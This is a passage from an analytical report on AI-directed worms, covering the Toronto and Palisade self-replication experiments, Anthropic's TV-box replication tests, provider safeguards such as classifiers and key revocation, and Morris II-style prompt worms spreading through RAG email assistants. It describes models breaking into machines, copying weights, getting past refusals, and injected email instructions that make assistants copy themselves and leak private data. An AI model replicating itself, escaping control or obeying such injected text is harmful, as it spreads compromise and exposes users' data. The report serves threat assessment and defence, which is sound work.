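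In the main runs, the researchers supplied the computing power through the shared pool. The network's five GPU machines had no actual GPUs, and copies of the worm sent their queries back through earlier copies to the first machine, which passed them on to the pool. Guan and colleagues say this did not inflate the success rates, because the worm is designed to fall back on models already running elsewhere. They concede that the worm may have spread faster than it would for an attacker starting with a single GPU. Because of this setup, the main runs also did not test one of their central claims, that the worm has no single point of failure because its copies can use each other's GPUs.

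In a separate test with real GPUs, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to the five machines and measured only the copying. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), it installed the model, ran it and started a copy of itself that used it. Ordinary copying, without a local model, worked in 30 of the 32. Most of the difference came from trouble setting up the software that runs the model, which the researchers think better preparation could largely prevent. In the main runs, the worm took control of between three and four of the five GPU machines on average. At a 68.8% success rate, it would have ended up with two or three working models per run.

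The experiment tested every part of a self-sustaining worm, but not all of them together over many generations. The Palisade chain ran the complete loop, but over only three hops and against easier targets.

### Outside reactions and the missing replication

Some experts were alarmed despite these limits. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", referring to an Anthropic model that had exposed many unpatched flaws in companies' software. He argued that Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, while the Toronto worm shows that smaller models anyone can download are now good enough to direct a worm. The experiment supports this for known weaknesses, but it does not support a comparison with Mythos at finding new ones.

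Tom Vazdar, a professor at the Open Institute of Technology, told Live Science that if defenders patch one hole, the worm "finds another". This is true of the network as a whole, because the weaknesses differed from machine to machine and no single patch would have protected more than a few. It is less clear for an individual machine, because the researchers generally planted one route into each and nobody tested whether the worm would find a second after the owner closed the first. Bob Hutchins, who teaches at Lipscomb University, said in the same article that prompt patching, strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) would still help.

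Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, raised a different objection with Goldman. A worm that runs its own model has to move very large files around the network, and security teams could notice the traffic. He expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models get smaller. It is also weaker against the Toronto design, because only copies on GPU machines need the model file. The others send those machines text queries, which produce far less traffic.

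Horwitz thinks attackers will more likely use AI in the near term to improve individual steps of an attack, such as choosing a method or stealing passwords. Nothing in the experiment contradicts him. The worm's biggest failures came from having to complete every step without help, and a person correcting its malformed commands would prevent many of them.

David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, and added that the same technology can help defenders find and fix weaknesses. The researchers thank Lie for comments on the paper, so his view is not fully independent.

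The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it on 25 June 2026. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment from the published details, because Guan and colleagues withhold the code, the name of the model and much of the harness. They are working with their university on a procedure that would let vetted researchers request access for defensive work. Withholding these details makes misuse harder, but it also means the success rates come only from one team's runs on a network the same team designed.

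## How the model's version and safeguards change the result

Guan and colleagues tested only one model, so their experiment doesn't show how much further a stronger one would have got. In the Palisade study, Air and colleagues gave nearly the same task to ten models, including three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. The newest versions did far better than ones released less than a year earlier. But the most successful model was closed, and the makers of closed models have ways to stop people from using them for attacks. How much a stronger model helps a worm therefore depends partly on who can get hold of it.

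### The Palisade task

Most runs used two simulated machines. The agent started on the first and had to break into a small web application on the second, then set up a language model and a harness there.

Air and colleagues divided the task into eight milestones. Four cover the break-in: finding the web application, extracting login details from it, logging in to the machine, and confirming administrator control. Four cover the copying: locating the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from the new copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered test queries, whether or not it could attack another machine.

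Unlike the open-weight models, the closed models Claude and GPT could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their makers' servers. They instead installed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, whose files the researchers had put on the first machine. Landymore writes in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that the successful models copied their own weights, but only the Qwen models did so. In the same article, Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the study, warned that a rogue AI will soon be able to copy out its weights and spread to thousands of computers. The study does not show a closed model copying out its own weights, and anybody can download the weights that Claude and GPT copied.

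In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, described the result more modestly as "more a worm with a planner attached". That is a fair description of both kinds of run.

### What improved between versions

In the table, refusals are a share of all runs. The other columns show how many of the remaining runs reached each point. The number after each Qwen model's name is its parameter count in billions.

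| Model | Refused | Took control | Transferred weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 6 of 43 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 4 of 40 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 3 of 50 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 42 of 127 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 46 of 82 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
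| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 of 26 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 of 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, so almost all of the later progress in the closed models was in copying the model onto it. Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them, but only 6 of the 26 models it started answered a query, compared with 29 of 34 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 together transferred the weights in 42 runs but started the model in only one, and that model never answered.

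With about 36 runs per version, the difference between Opus 4's 6% and Opus 4.5's 16% could easily be chance, but the jump to 81% is too large for that. Three versions per family are too few to establish a steady trend, and most of the improvement in both families came with the latest release.

The targets were too easy to show which of the closed models is the best attacker. Jamieson O'Reilly of Dvuln compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Landymore, and said the outcome might look much less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) used harder targets in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, though also without active defenders. They built 300 test servers around 30 published flaws. Each server ran one flawed service alongside one or three sound ones, and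 the agent received only the server's address.

Luo and colleagues tested 19 open-weight and closed models, which broke into between 10.7% and 69.3% of the servers. More capable models generally did better. The test ended at the break-in, so the success rates would be lower if the agent also had to copy a model. Luo and colleagues attribute the strongest models' failures mainly to their tools and how the models used them, and less to poor reasoning. Similarly, the Toronto worm often had the right plan but typed the wrong command.

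Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, since both produced a working copy in 33% of runs. The rates match partly because the two models had different tasks. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself and fits on one GPU, while GPT-5.4 had to set up the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two. GPT-5.4 was the better attacker, taking control of the target in 94% of runs compared with 58% for Qwen3.6-27B, but it lost its lead while installing the larger model. The harnesses also differed, with a single agent doing the whole job for the closed models and separate agents breaking in and copying for the open-weight models.

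That split caused new failures. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of them. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to the agent running out of context or the transfer timing out, "rather than capability limits". The distinction is not very clear, because keeping track of a long task is also a capability, and a better harness can partly make up for a lack of it, as it did in Toronto.

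### From one hop to three

Qwen3.5-122B's success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% at successive hops come from separate sets of runs, so no single run had to complete all three. After a success, the researchers saved the state of the captured machine and started many new runs from it, giving 114 attempts at the second hop and 421 at the third, including refusals. This is a sensible way to collect data on later hops, but the separate rates don't show how rarely a chain would reach them.

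If each copy tries once, an unaided chain has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing three hops (19% × 9% × 6%), or about 1 in 11,000 if refusals count as failures. A real worm would do much better because each copy would try more than once. With ten attempts each, the first copy would make 1.9 others on average, but each of those would make only 0.9, and each copy in the next generation 0.6, so R would be below 1 from the second hop onwards. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 16 attempts to replace itself.

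The decline came after agents had transferred the weights. At the first hop, all nine transferred models ended up answering queries, compared with 10 of 22 at the second and 6 of 16 at the third. Break-ins succeeded in 64%, 94% and 96% of runs at the three hops, and the share of runs that transferred the weights barely changed. One possible reason for the decline is that agents at the later hops worked from installations that an earlier agent had set up, while the researchers had set up the first. The study did not test this, and the targets also differed from hop to hop. Air and colleagues conclude that the copies mostly kept their abilities, which is true of breaking in but less clearly true of the steps after the transfer. If each generation does leave a slightly worse installation than the one before, a worm's R would fall as it moves further from its starting point, even in a network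 full of vulnerable machines.

In another set of runs, the new copy also had to start the next attack by itself. Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs. Air and colleagues call this 6% rate close to the ordinary first-hop rate of 19%. It is only about a third as high, although with so few runs the difference could be chance.

The three-hop chain across rented machines used Qwen3.6-27B. At that model's first-hop success rate of one in three, three hops in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. One complete chain is therefore unsurprising if the researchers made a few dozen attempts, but they do not report how many chains failed. They also set up each machine in advance so that the next target was easy to find. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to such a worm in the wild is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

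Small gains in the success rate of each hop compound into a large effect over several hops. If an open-weight model could copy itself as reliably as Opus 4.6 copied Qwen, about half of all chains would complete three hops with a single attempt per copy. Opus 4.6 could not produce such a chain, because each copy it makes is a Qwen model with Qwen's success rates. If an attacker used Opus 4.6 for the first hop and Qwen3.5-122B for the next two, about 0.5% of chains would complete all three.

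### Refusals

In the study, GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. OpenAI's models refused more with each version (6%, 33%, then 56% of runs), while Anthropic's three models refused in 0% to 14%. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78% at the third. Air and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions changed how often models refused. A model's refusal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the model was tested.

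Including refusals lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%, which moves it below Qwen3.6-27B at 27%. Opus 4.6 still leads with 73%.

A refusal matters more in the middle of an outbreak than at the start, because the person launching a worm can ask again. If a copy refuses on a captured machine, that branch of the worm ends unless its software retries. At the third hop, a refusal rate of 78% would reduce R to about a fifth of its value without refusals. But the Qwen refusal rates apply to an attacker who has not trained the refusals out. The maker of a closed model can keep its refusals in place, although Air and colleagues consider them fragile there too, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often completed the task once they had accepted it.

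### What a provider can do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also use a misuse classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look like an attack, even if the model would have complied. Most of the 2026 evidence about these classifiers comes from the model providers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it uses on its public models, and that the company says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins.

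That is plausible, because the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, but it is the company's own judgement of what would have happened. The Palisade runs give some reason for doubt, because Opus 4.6, used over a remote connection, took control of the target in 35 of 40 runs despite whatever safeguards applied there. Anthropic may have tightened its safeguards since then. Even with better engineering, classifiers will not always be able to tell a hired security tester from a criminal, because the two may send nearly identical requests. Blocking both would stop some attacks but also some defensive work.

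A provider can also close an account or revoke an API key, the code that identifies a customer's program when it contacts the model. If all of a worm's copies query a closed model through one account, revoking the key would cut off every copy at once, however high R is, while cleaning infected machines one by one only shortens the life of individual copies. A worm might also be easier to notice than other misuse, since many unrelated machines would be using the same key. The provider would still have to notice it and find every key it uses. Neither the Palisade nor the Toronto experiment tested revoking access.

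The best figures on account bans concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, rather than malware. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报 reports in *Anthropic警告小型AI年底前或能自我复制 扩散风险升高* that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and says its new safeguards cut the amount of data that distillers obtain by 90–99%. A provider can evidently close many accounts, but the total also suggests that determined customers open new ones. These measures also affect worms indirectly, because distillation is one way for other developers to catch up with closed models, and limiting it may delay equally capable open-weight ones.

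The strictest control is to release a model only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May the UK's AI Security Institute tested a newer version on two simulated networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second network before. The newer version also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the restriction denied other users a real advantage at the time.

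The security company Vidoc argued in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (April 2026) that much of this was already available elsewhere. It tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on since-patched flaws that Mythos had found, and says the key building blocks were within reach of both models, but using them reliably was still the hard part. This is a vendor's claim about cases whose answers were already public, but it is compatible with the institute's result, which measured complete attacks. A worm must complete the whole attack on machine after machine, so it needs reliability more than a person looking for a single flaw does. Limited release therefore probably hinders worm-builders more than Vidoc's title suggests, at least until someone publicly releases a comparable model.

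### Open-weight models and the lag behind closed ones

Most of these controls don't apply to an open-weight model. The classifiers, accounts and keys are part of the provider's service, which a worm like Toronto's never contacts. The maker can limit release only before it publishes the weights. The model still has its refusal training, but an attacker can remove it.

A closed model can also install an open-weight model that the closed model's provider cannot stop. After Opus 4.6 installs Qwen on a captured machine, Anthropic can still cut off Opus 4.6, but the Qwen copy keeps running. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Hugging Face could remove the file, which would hinder copies that download it but not those that transfer the weights directly between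 machines.

So provider controls mainly delay misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. The Palisade results suggest a short lag. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and by early May an open-weight model had matched its end-to-end rate, subject to the reservations above. However, no open-weight model in the study came near Opus 4.6.

Anthropic published a newer test in October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the whole replication sequence in simplified tests. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines in an isolated network in four of five runs and seven machines in the other.

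GLM-5.2 succeeded on 39 of 40 machines, a higher rate than Opus 4.6 achieved in the Palisade study, about eight months after Opus 4.6 was released. GLM-5.2 had an easier job, though, so the lag between the two can't be taken as eight months. Instead of copying itself, it installed a separate 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the one Opus 4.6 had to set up. The researchers had also removed some security steps, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Still, within half a year, open-weight models went from succeeding at most one time in three to succeeding almost every time on a related task.

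The two groups seem to disagree about small models. Zhou and Freeman write that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. In Palisade's test five months earlier, however, Qwen3.6-27B had completed a three-hop chain. The disagreement is probably mostly about what counts as being able to replicate. Palisade told its agent which machine to attack, and the target always had a powerful GPU. Even so, Qwen3.6-27B failed in two runs out of three, so it is reasonable to say that it cannot yet do the task reliably.

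Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The Palisade study gives this slight support. Qwen3.6-35B broke in successfully 81% of the time, up from 36% for Qwen3.5-35B, the previous version of the same size. But Qwen3.6-35B produced working copies in only 4 of 31 runs, so small models would have to improve at copying much faster than this pair did to match GLM-5.2 by then.

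## The computing power a worm must find

An agent worm needs a running model to plan an attack, but most machines it could infect are too weak to run a good one. The worm has four options. It can run the model on a captured machine with a GPU, split it across many weak devices, or have its copies query a model on another infected machine or on a commercial provider's service.

### What each option costs

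The size of a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters times the space each one occupies. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest open-weight model in the Palisade study, has 122 billion parameters and about 119 gigabytes (GB) of weights, or about one byte per parameter. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter would need about 60 GB but be somewhat less accurate. The machine normally has to hold all the weights in memory while the model runs. The table uses Qwen3.5-122B for the first option and a model with 26 billion parameters for the second.

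| Where the model runs | What each new machine must hold | What crosses the network | What might give the worm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A captured GPU machine | The whole model, about 119 GB | The whole model, once per machine | One very large transfer |
| 15 weak devices together | 1–2 GB each | 1–2 GB per device, then constant small messages | Devices that keep contacting the same strangers |
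| Another infected machine | The harness | Text queries and answers | Many machines contacting one |
| A provider's service | The harness | Text queries and answers | Requests that the provider can read, and a bill |

Copying 119 GB takes 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common between servers, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A worm the size of WannaCry would cross the same home connection in a couple of seconds. Experts told Live Science that such large transfers would stand out on a monitored company network. They would stand out less where staff work with AI models and regularly move such files. A worm could also download the weights from a public site, which avoids copying them between infected machines but brings just as many gigabytes into the network.

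According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, defenders benefit because a worm must choose between hiding and spreading quickly. Sending 119 GB at a tenth of full speed would attract less attention, but each transfer would take more than two and a half hours.

Only some copies need their own model, because the rest can query a captured GPU machine, as in the worm that Guan and colleagues designed. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote the Mirai study, expects real AI botnets (networks of hijacked devices) to work more like this. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he compares them to a dropper, a type of malware that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Each device would hold only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the botnet.

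This design avoids most of the traffic, but the worm depends on how many GPU machines it finds. If 15% of the machines it captures have a suitable GPU, as in the Toronto network, and it starts a model on 69% of those, it gains one model for about every ten machines captured. If only 1% have a suitable GPU, it needs about 145 captured machines for each new model. It is hard to say which case is closer to reality, because there does not seem to be a public count of how many vulnerable machines on the internet have a suitable GPU. The researchers chose 15% for a small artificial network, and the share is probably much lower among home devices.

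The fourth option needs no captured hardware to run the model. According to TechRadar, Anthropic describes an "API-based replicator" that steals credentials for commercial AI services and runs on the victims' accounts. Such a worm could use much stronger models than a household device can run. If it collected new keys as it spread, it would lose only some of its copies whenever the provider revoked one. It would then be limited by the share of captured machines that store a usable key, which is probably small outside software companies.

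### Running a model on cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman focused on the second option in their report of 12 October 2026, because household devices are numerous and poorly protected. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, small computers that stream video to a television, for about $55 each. They networked the boxes and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, across them.

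The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. The model was a good choice for weak hardware because it uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, which is what "A4B" in its name means, though it has to keep all of them in memory.

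TV boxes run models poorly even compared with other cheap machines. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, ran the same model on an old storage server without a GPU and got about 5.2 tokens per second. The server cost less than $300, while the 15 boxes cost about $825. A worm that found one forgotten server like this would run the model about 13 times as fast as on the 15 boxes, without having to keep 15 devices working together. But TV boxes are much more common in people's homes.

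Memory is the other limit. The boxes in the experiment had 4 GB each, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury among cheap set-top boxes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tested how large a model fits on a 4 GB board that already controls some of his household devices. A compressed one-billion-parameter model took up 768 MB and wrote about 13 tokens per second while the board kept doing its normal job. The four-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB, but the board had only 3 GB to spare.

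Saxton's small model passed six of eight simple checks. It followed three rules about how to write its answers, but when he asked for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced a command to switch the light on. He tested it with only six prompts on one evening, and none involved hacking. Still, a model that makes this sort of mistake seems unlikely to be able to carry out an attack with dozens of steps. A worm could fit a larger model on the board by stopping its normal work, but then the lights would stop responding and the owner would probably investigate.

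A model has to be set up on a device as well as fit on it, and devices differ a lot. Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, do this setup. It got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which included small developer boards, Apple computers, a PC with a gaming GPU and specialised data-centre chips from Google and AMD. Mirai already ran on several kinds of processor, but Bailey told Engadget that a person had to at least recompile the malware for each new kind. A model could automate that work, though Bailey did not think Anthropic had demonstrated this "in a compelling way". Success on eight of nine hardware types is also little evidence of how often each attempt succeeds.

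Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the success rate of copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. In the Palisade runs, by contrast, Qwen3.5-122B's rate of working copies fell with each hop. The two experiments measured different tasks, but the first suggests that inherited notes can raise a worm's success rate as it spreads, at least while it keeps meeting similar hardware. If the other quantities stay the same, going from 45% to 84% nearly doubles R.

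### The model that spread and the models that fit

None of the TV boxes infected another device. Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, where GLM-5.2 took over all eight in four of five trials. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* merges the two tests and says that the program spread through smart televisions. The distinction matters because GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the boxes.

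GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and its weights take up more than a terabyte, enough to fill the memory of over 250 such boxes. Throughout the test, it ran on a separate server outside the simulated devices. On each captured device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which answered queries but did not plan the next attack. All of the planning depended on that one server, so switching it off would have stopped the spread. The result is therefore better evidence for a worm that queries a model elsewhere than for one that carries its own.

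No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, Tom's Hardware reports. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they did not do so in any meaningful way. This counts against one plausible shortcut, in which a weak model on each device handles routine steps and consults a stronger model when stuck. The weak model has to recognise that it is stuck and explain the problem, and the ones Zhou and Freeman tested were bad at this.

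The break-in was also trivial, because the researchers had left a debugging connection open without a password on every device. According to Saxton, they call the results an upper bound for this reason. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as writing that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Bailey told Engadget that the term "self-replication" is "somewhat of a misnomer" when researchers split a model across devices, because no device receives a full copy. But a group of 15 devices could still set up another group of 15, so the reproduction number R should count groups in that case. This makes R harder to keep above 1, since a worm has to capture 15 devices that can communicate with each other to make one new copy.

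### A botnet the size of Kimwolf

The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, according to Scripps News. Many of these boxes run a stripped-down version of Android, and their manufacturers add no security features. Kimwolf spread as conventional malware, but Zhou and Freeman used its size to estimate how much computing power an AI worm could collect from such devices.

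Two million TV boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 instances of Gemma4-26B-A4B. At 0.39 tokens per second each, they would produce about 52,000 tokens per second in total. Anthropic estimates that this is equivalent to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs, or five standard eight-GPU servers. One H100 therefore does the work of about 50,000 TV boxes, and a worm would gain as much computing power from one badly protected eight-GPU server as from about 400,000 of them.

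Even 40 GPUs is probably too high. The 15 boxes were on the same local network, which helped their speed considerably, according to Tom's Hardware. In a botnet, the members of a group could be in different homes. At 0.39 tokens per second, each token takes about 2.6 seconds. If the boxes handle each token one after another and every hand-off over the internet adds 0.05 seconds, a token takes 3.3 seconds and the speed falls to about 0.3 tokens per second. Other ways of splitting a model need many more exchanges per token, so they would slow down more.

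The traffic between these devices would be very heavy and easy to detect during the first installation, when gigabytes of weights have to reach each group, but it may be modest once the model is running. A box that handles one slice of the model passes on only a few thousand numbers (several kilobytes) per token, and at this speed the model produces a token only every few seconds. Tom's Hardware also expects the volume of traffic to make these devices very easy to detect, but after installation defenders would be more likely to notice its pattern, such as a TV box that exchanges data day and night with the same 14 unknown devices.

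The low speed slows the worm's spread. From the number of tokens used in its set-up tests, Anthropic estimates that getting a model running on a new target at TV-box speed would take 28–51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B. If each group of 15 boxes sets up one new group in the time estimated for Gemma4, the number of groups doubles every three to six days. Going from one group to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, or about 50 to 106 days. This assumes that the worm spends no time finding or breaking into devices and that nobody removes any infected devices.

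Tom's Hardware gives a far more discouraging figure of around 6,300 agent-years in total (two million devices multiplied by 28 hours each). The copies would work in parallel, so the work comes to about 17 days for each of 133,000 groups. In practice the worm would need longer, because most of the groups would exist only near the end, but not thousands of years.

The two calculations also differ in how much work they assume one new group requires. The estimate of 50 to 106 days assumes that one set-up covers all 15 boxes, while Tom's Hardware counts a separate set-up for every device. If the model had to work out each box from scratch, each doubling would take 15 times as long, and 17 doublings would take between two and four years. The shorter estimate is probably closer for a botnet of similar devices, because a model that has set up one box can save the steps as an ordinary script and reuse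 them. Tom's Hardware suggests such a hybrid, with conventional code for routine work and a model for surprises. A varied collection of devices would produce more surprises, and the model could reuse less of its earlier work.

Removal is a bigger problem for the worm than the amount of work. According to NDTV, Zhou and Freeman cite figures from internet providers' earlier clean-up of Mirai. Quarantining infected homes cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when providers did not notify customers. If devices drop out at a steady rate, an infection lasts 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification. If a whole group lasted as long as a single device, a worm that needs three to six days to make each new group would have an R between about 0.9 and 1.9 with quarantine, and between 1.7 and 3.5 without notification. The difference between 5.5 and 10.4 days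 would have had little effect on WannaCry or Slammer, since most of their spread was over within a day.

A group of devices would fail sooner than a single device, though. If each TV box lasts 10.4 days on average, the first of 15 drops out after about 17 hours, and the model stops because part of it is missing. The group would need much longer than that to set up another. The model also stops whenever someone unplugs a box, until the box is back on. A worm of this kind would need spare devices and software that replaces lost ones without human help, and both would reduce the number of instances that two million devices could run.

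The comparison with GPUs understates the harm such a botnet could do, because much of that harm requires no AI. Mirai's operators used everyday devices to flood the PlayStation Network with traffic. According to Engadget, the attack also hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made many of the largest sites unreachable for users in the United States and Europe in 2016. A worm could use its model sparingly to get onto unfamiliar devices, then use those devices for similar attacks. Computing power would then limit how fast the botnet grows but have little effect on how much damage it does.

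### The projection for small models

If small models match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, as Zhou and Freeman project, the same model could direct the attack and run on a group of captured devices. They extrapolated from small models' past gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one measure of general ability.

General ability is an imperfect guide to whether a model can replicate itself. Replication requires completing many steps in a row without a serious mistake, and a small model can score well on tests with short questions but still fail at this. The small models that Zhou and Freeman tested had this problem. Parameter count is not a fixed barrier either. In the Palisade study, Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies more often than Qwen3.5-122B, although it was less than a quarter of the size and only one version newer. Having a smaller file to copy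 helped.

As of late October 2026, nobody seems to have published results for a newer small model on the eight-device test, so the projection remains unconfirmed. Chris Canal, chief executive of EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have predicted a date around the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic's staff may know things about current research that he does not. The two dates are only about half a year apart. Both are estimates of when a small model could replicate at all, and neither implies that a worm would be fast or hard to remove.

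A better model would make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens per device, but a TV box would still produce each token just as slowly if the model were the same size. Faster household hardware would help the worm more. TechRadar mentions security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in chips for running small models as likely targets. As these devices replace older ones, 15 devices might produce much more than 0.39 tokens per second, though the gain depends on how much memory their makers include.

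Several critics accept the experiments but think the alarm is overstated. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the report, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing soon after publishing the report. But the report's figures are not especially alarming, since they equate the computing power of two million captured devices with that of 40 GPUs. They offer little support for a broader warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested, as Geo News reports, that an AI-run botnet might take over the whole internet in a year or less. That would require a worm that also captures much more powerful machines, a possibility Zhou and Freeman discuss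 but did not test.

Other experts are more worried. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that a system which spreads without relying on a central service might be difficult to contain. This is true of a worm that carries its own model, because there is no account to close or single server to switch off. It does not apply to the GLM-5.2 test, which used a single server that could be switched off. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers the scenario possible but says nobody knows how likely it is.

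Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, went further in the article on Formosa Deportiva, saying that "several breakout events" over the previous six months have settled whether AI worms are plausible. Those events are good evidence that AI agents can break into real systems. But in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, for example, the agents were closed models and did not have to find their own computing power. An agent that left its developer's servers would have to, and finding enough for a closed model the size of Mythos would be much harder than finding enough for the 26-billion-parameter model on the TV boxes.

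## Prompts that copy themselves between AI assistants

A prompt worm runs on its victims' own AI assistants, so computing power does not limit it. How far it spreads depends on how often an assistant reads the worm's text, whether the model obeys it, whether anybody checks the outgoing message, and how many recipients use a similar assistant.

### How the text travels

Many email assistants that draft messages for their owners use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that software searches the stored mail for messages similar to the current task and adds them to what the model reads. An attacker can send the owner an email that contains ordinary text plus instructions for a model, and the assistant stores it with the rest of the mail. When the owner later asks for a draft on a related subject, the search may return the attacker's email along with several others. If the model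 follows the instructions in it, the draft contains a normal message followed by a full copy of those instructions. Once the owner sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the instructions can spread again.

The instructions have to make the model follow orders in an email and repeat the whole text in its answer. The attacker usually adds a payload, such as an order to include private details from other emails.

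*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) contains a mock-up of a prompt worm, published a year before the first working one. The researchers gave a model an email with an instruction to send the same email to all of the owner's contacts, and the model looked up the contacts and wrote to each one. The researchers simulated the mail program, so no emails were actually sent. The test showed that a model could follow such an instruction, but it didn't measure how often one would.

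### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm of this kind in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) and named it Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988. They first tested it on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, using instructions in both text and images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Self-Propagating Worm Created to Target Generative AI Systems*.

A later version of the paper measures the worm in more detail. Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email assistant because a test on a real service could have released the worm. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it 100 real emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron and added the worm's email to every mailbox. The assistant then wrote 3,000 messages, a third from a subject line, a third by expanding a draft, and a third as replies.

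When the search passed 20 emails to the model, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both an exact copy of the worm and some private data. The rate was lower for messages written from a subject line, because the subjects did not mention Enron and so matched the worm's email poorly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new client with every fifth email. This overestimates the spread, because people write repeatedly to the same contacts, many contacts have no such assistant, and somebody has to send the draft.

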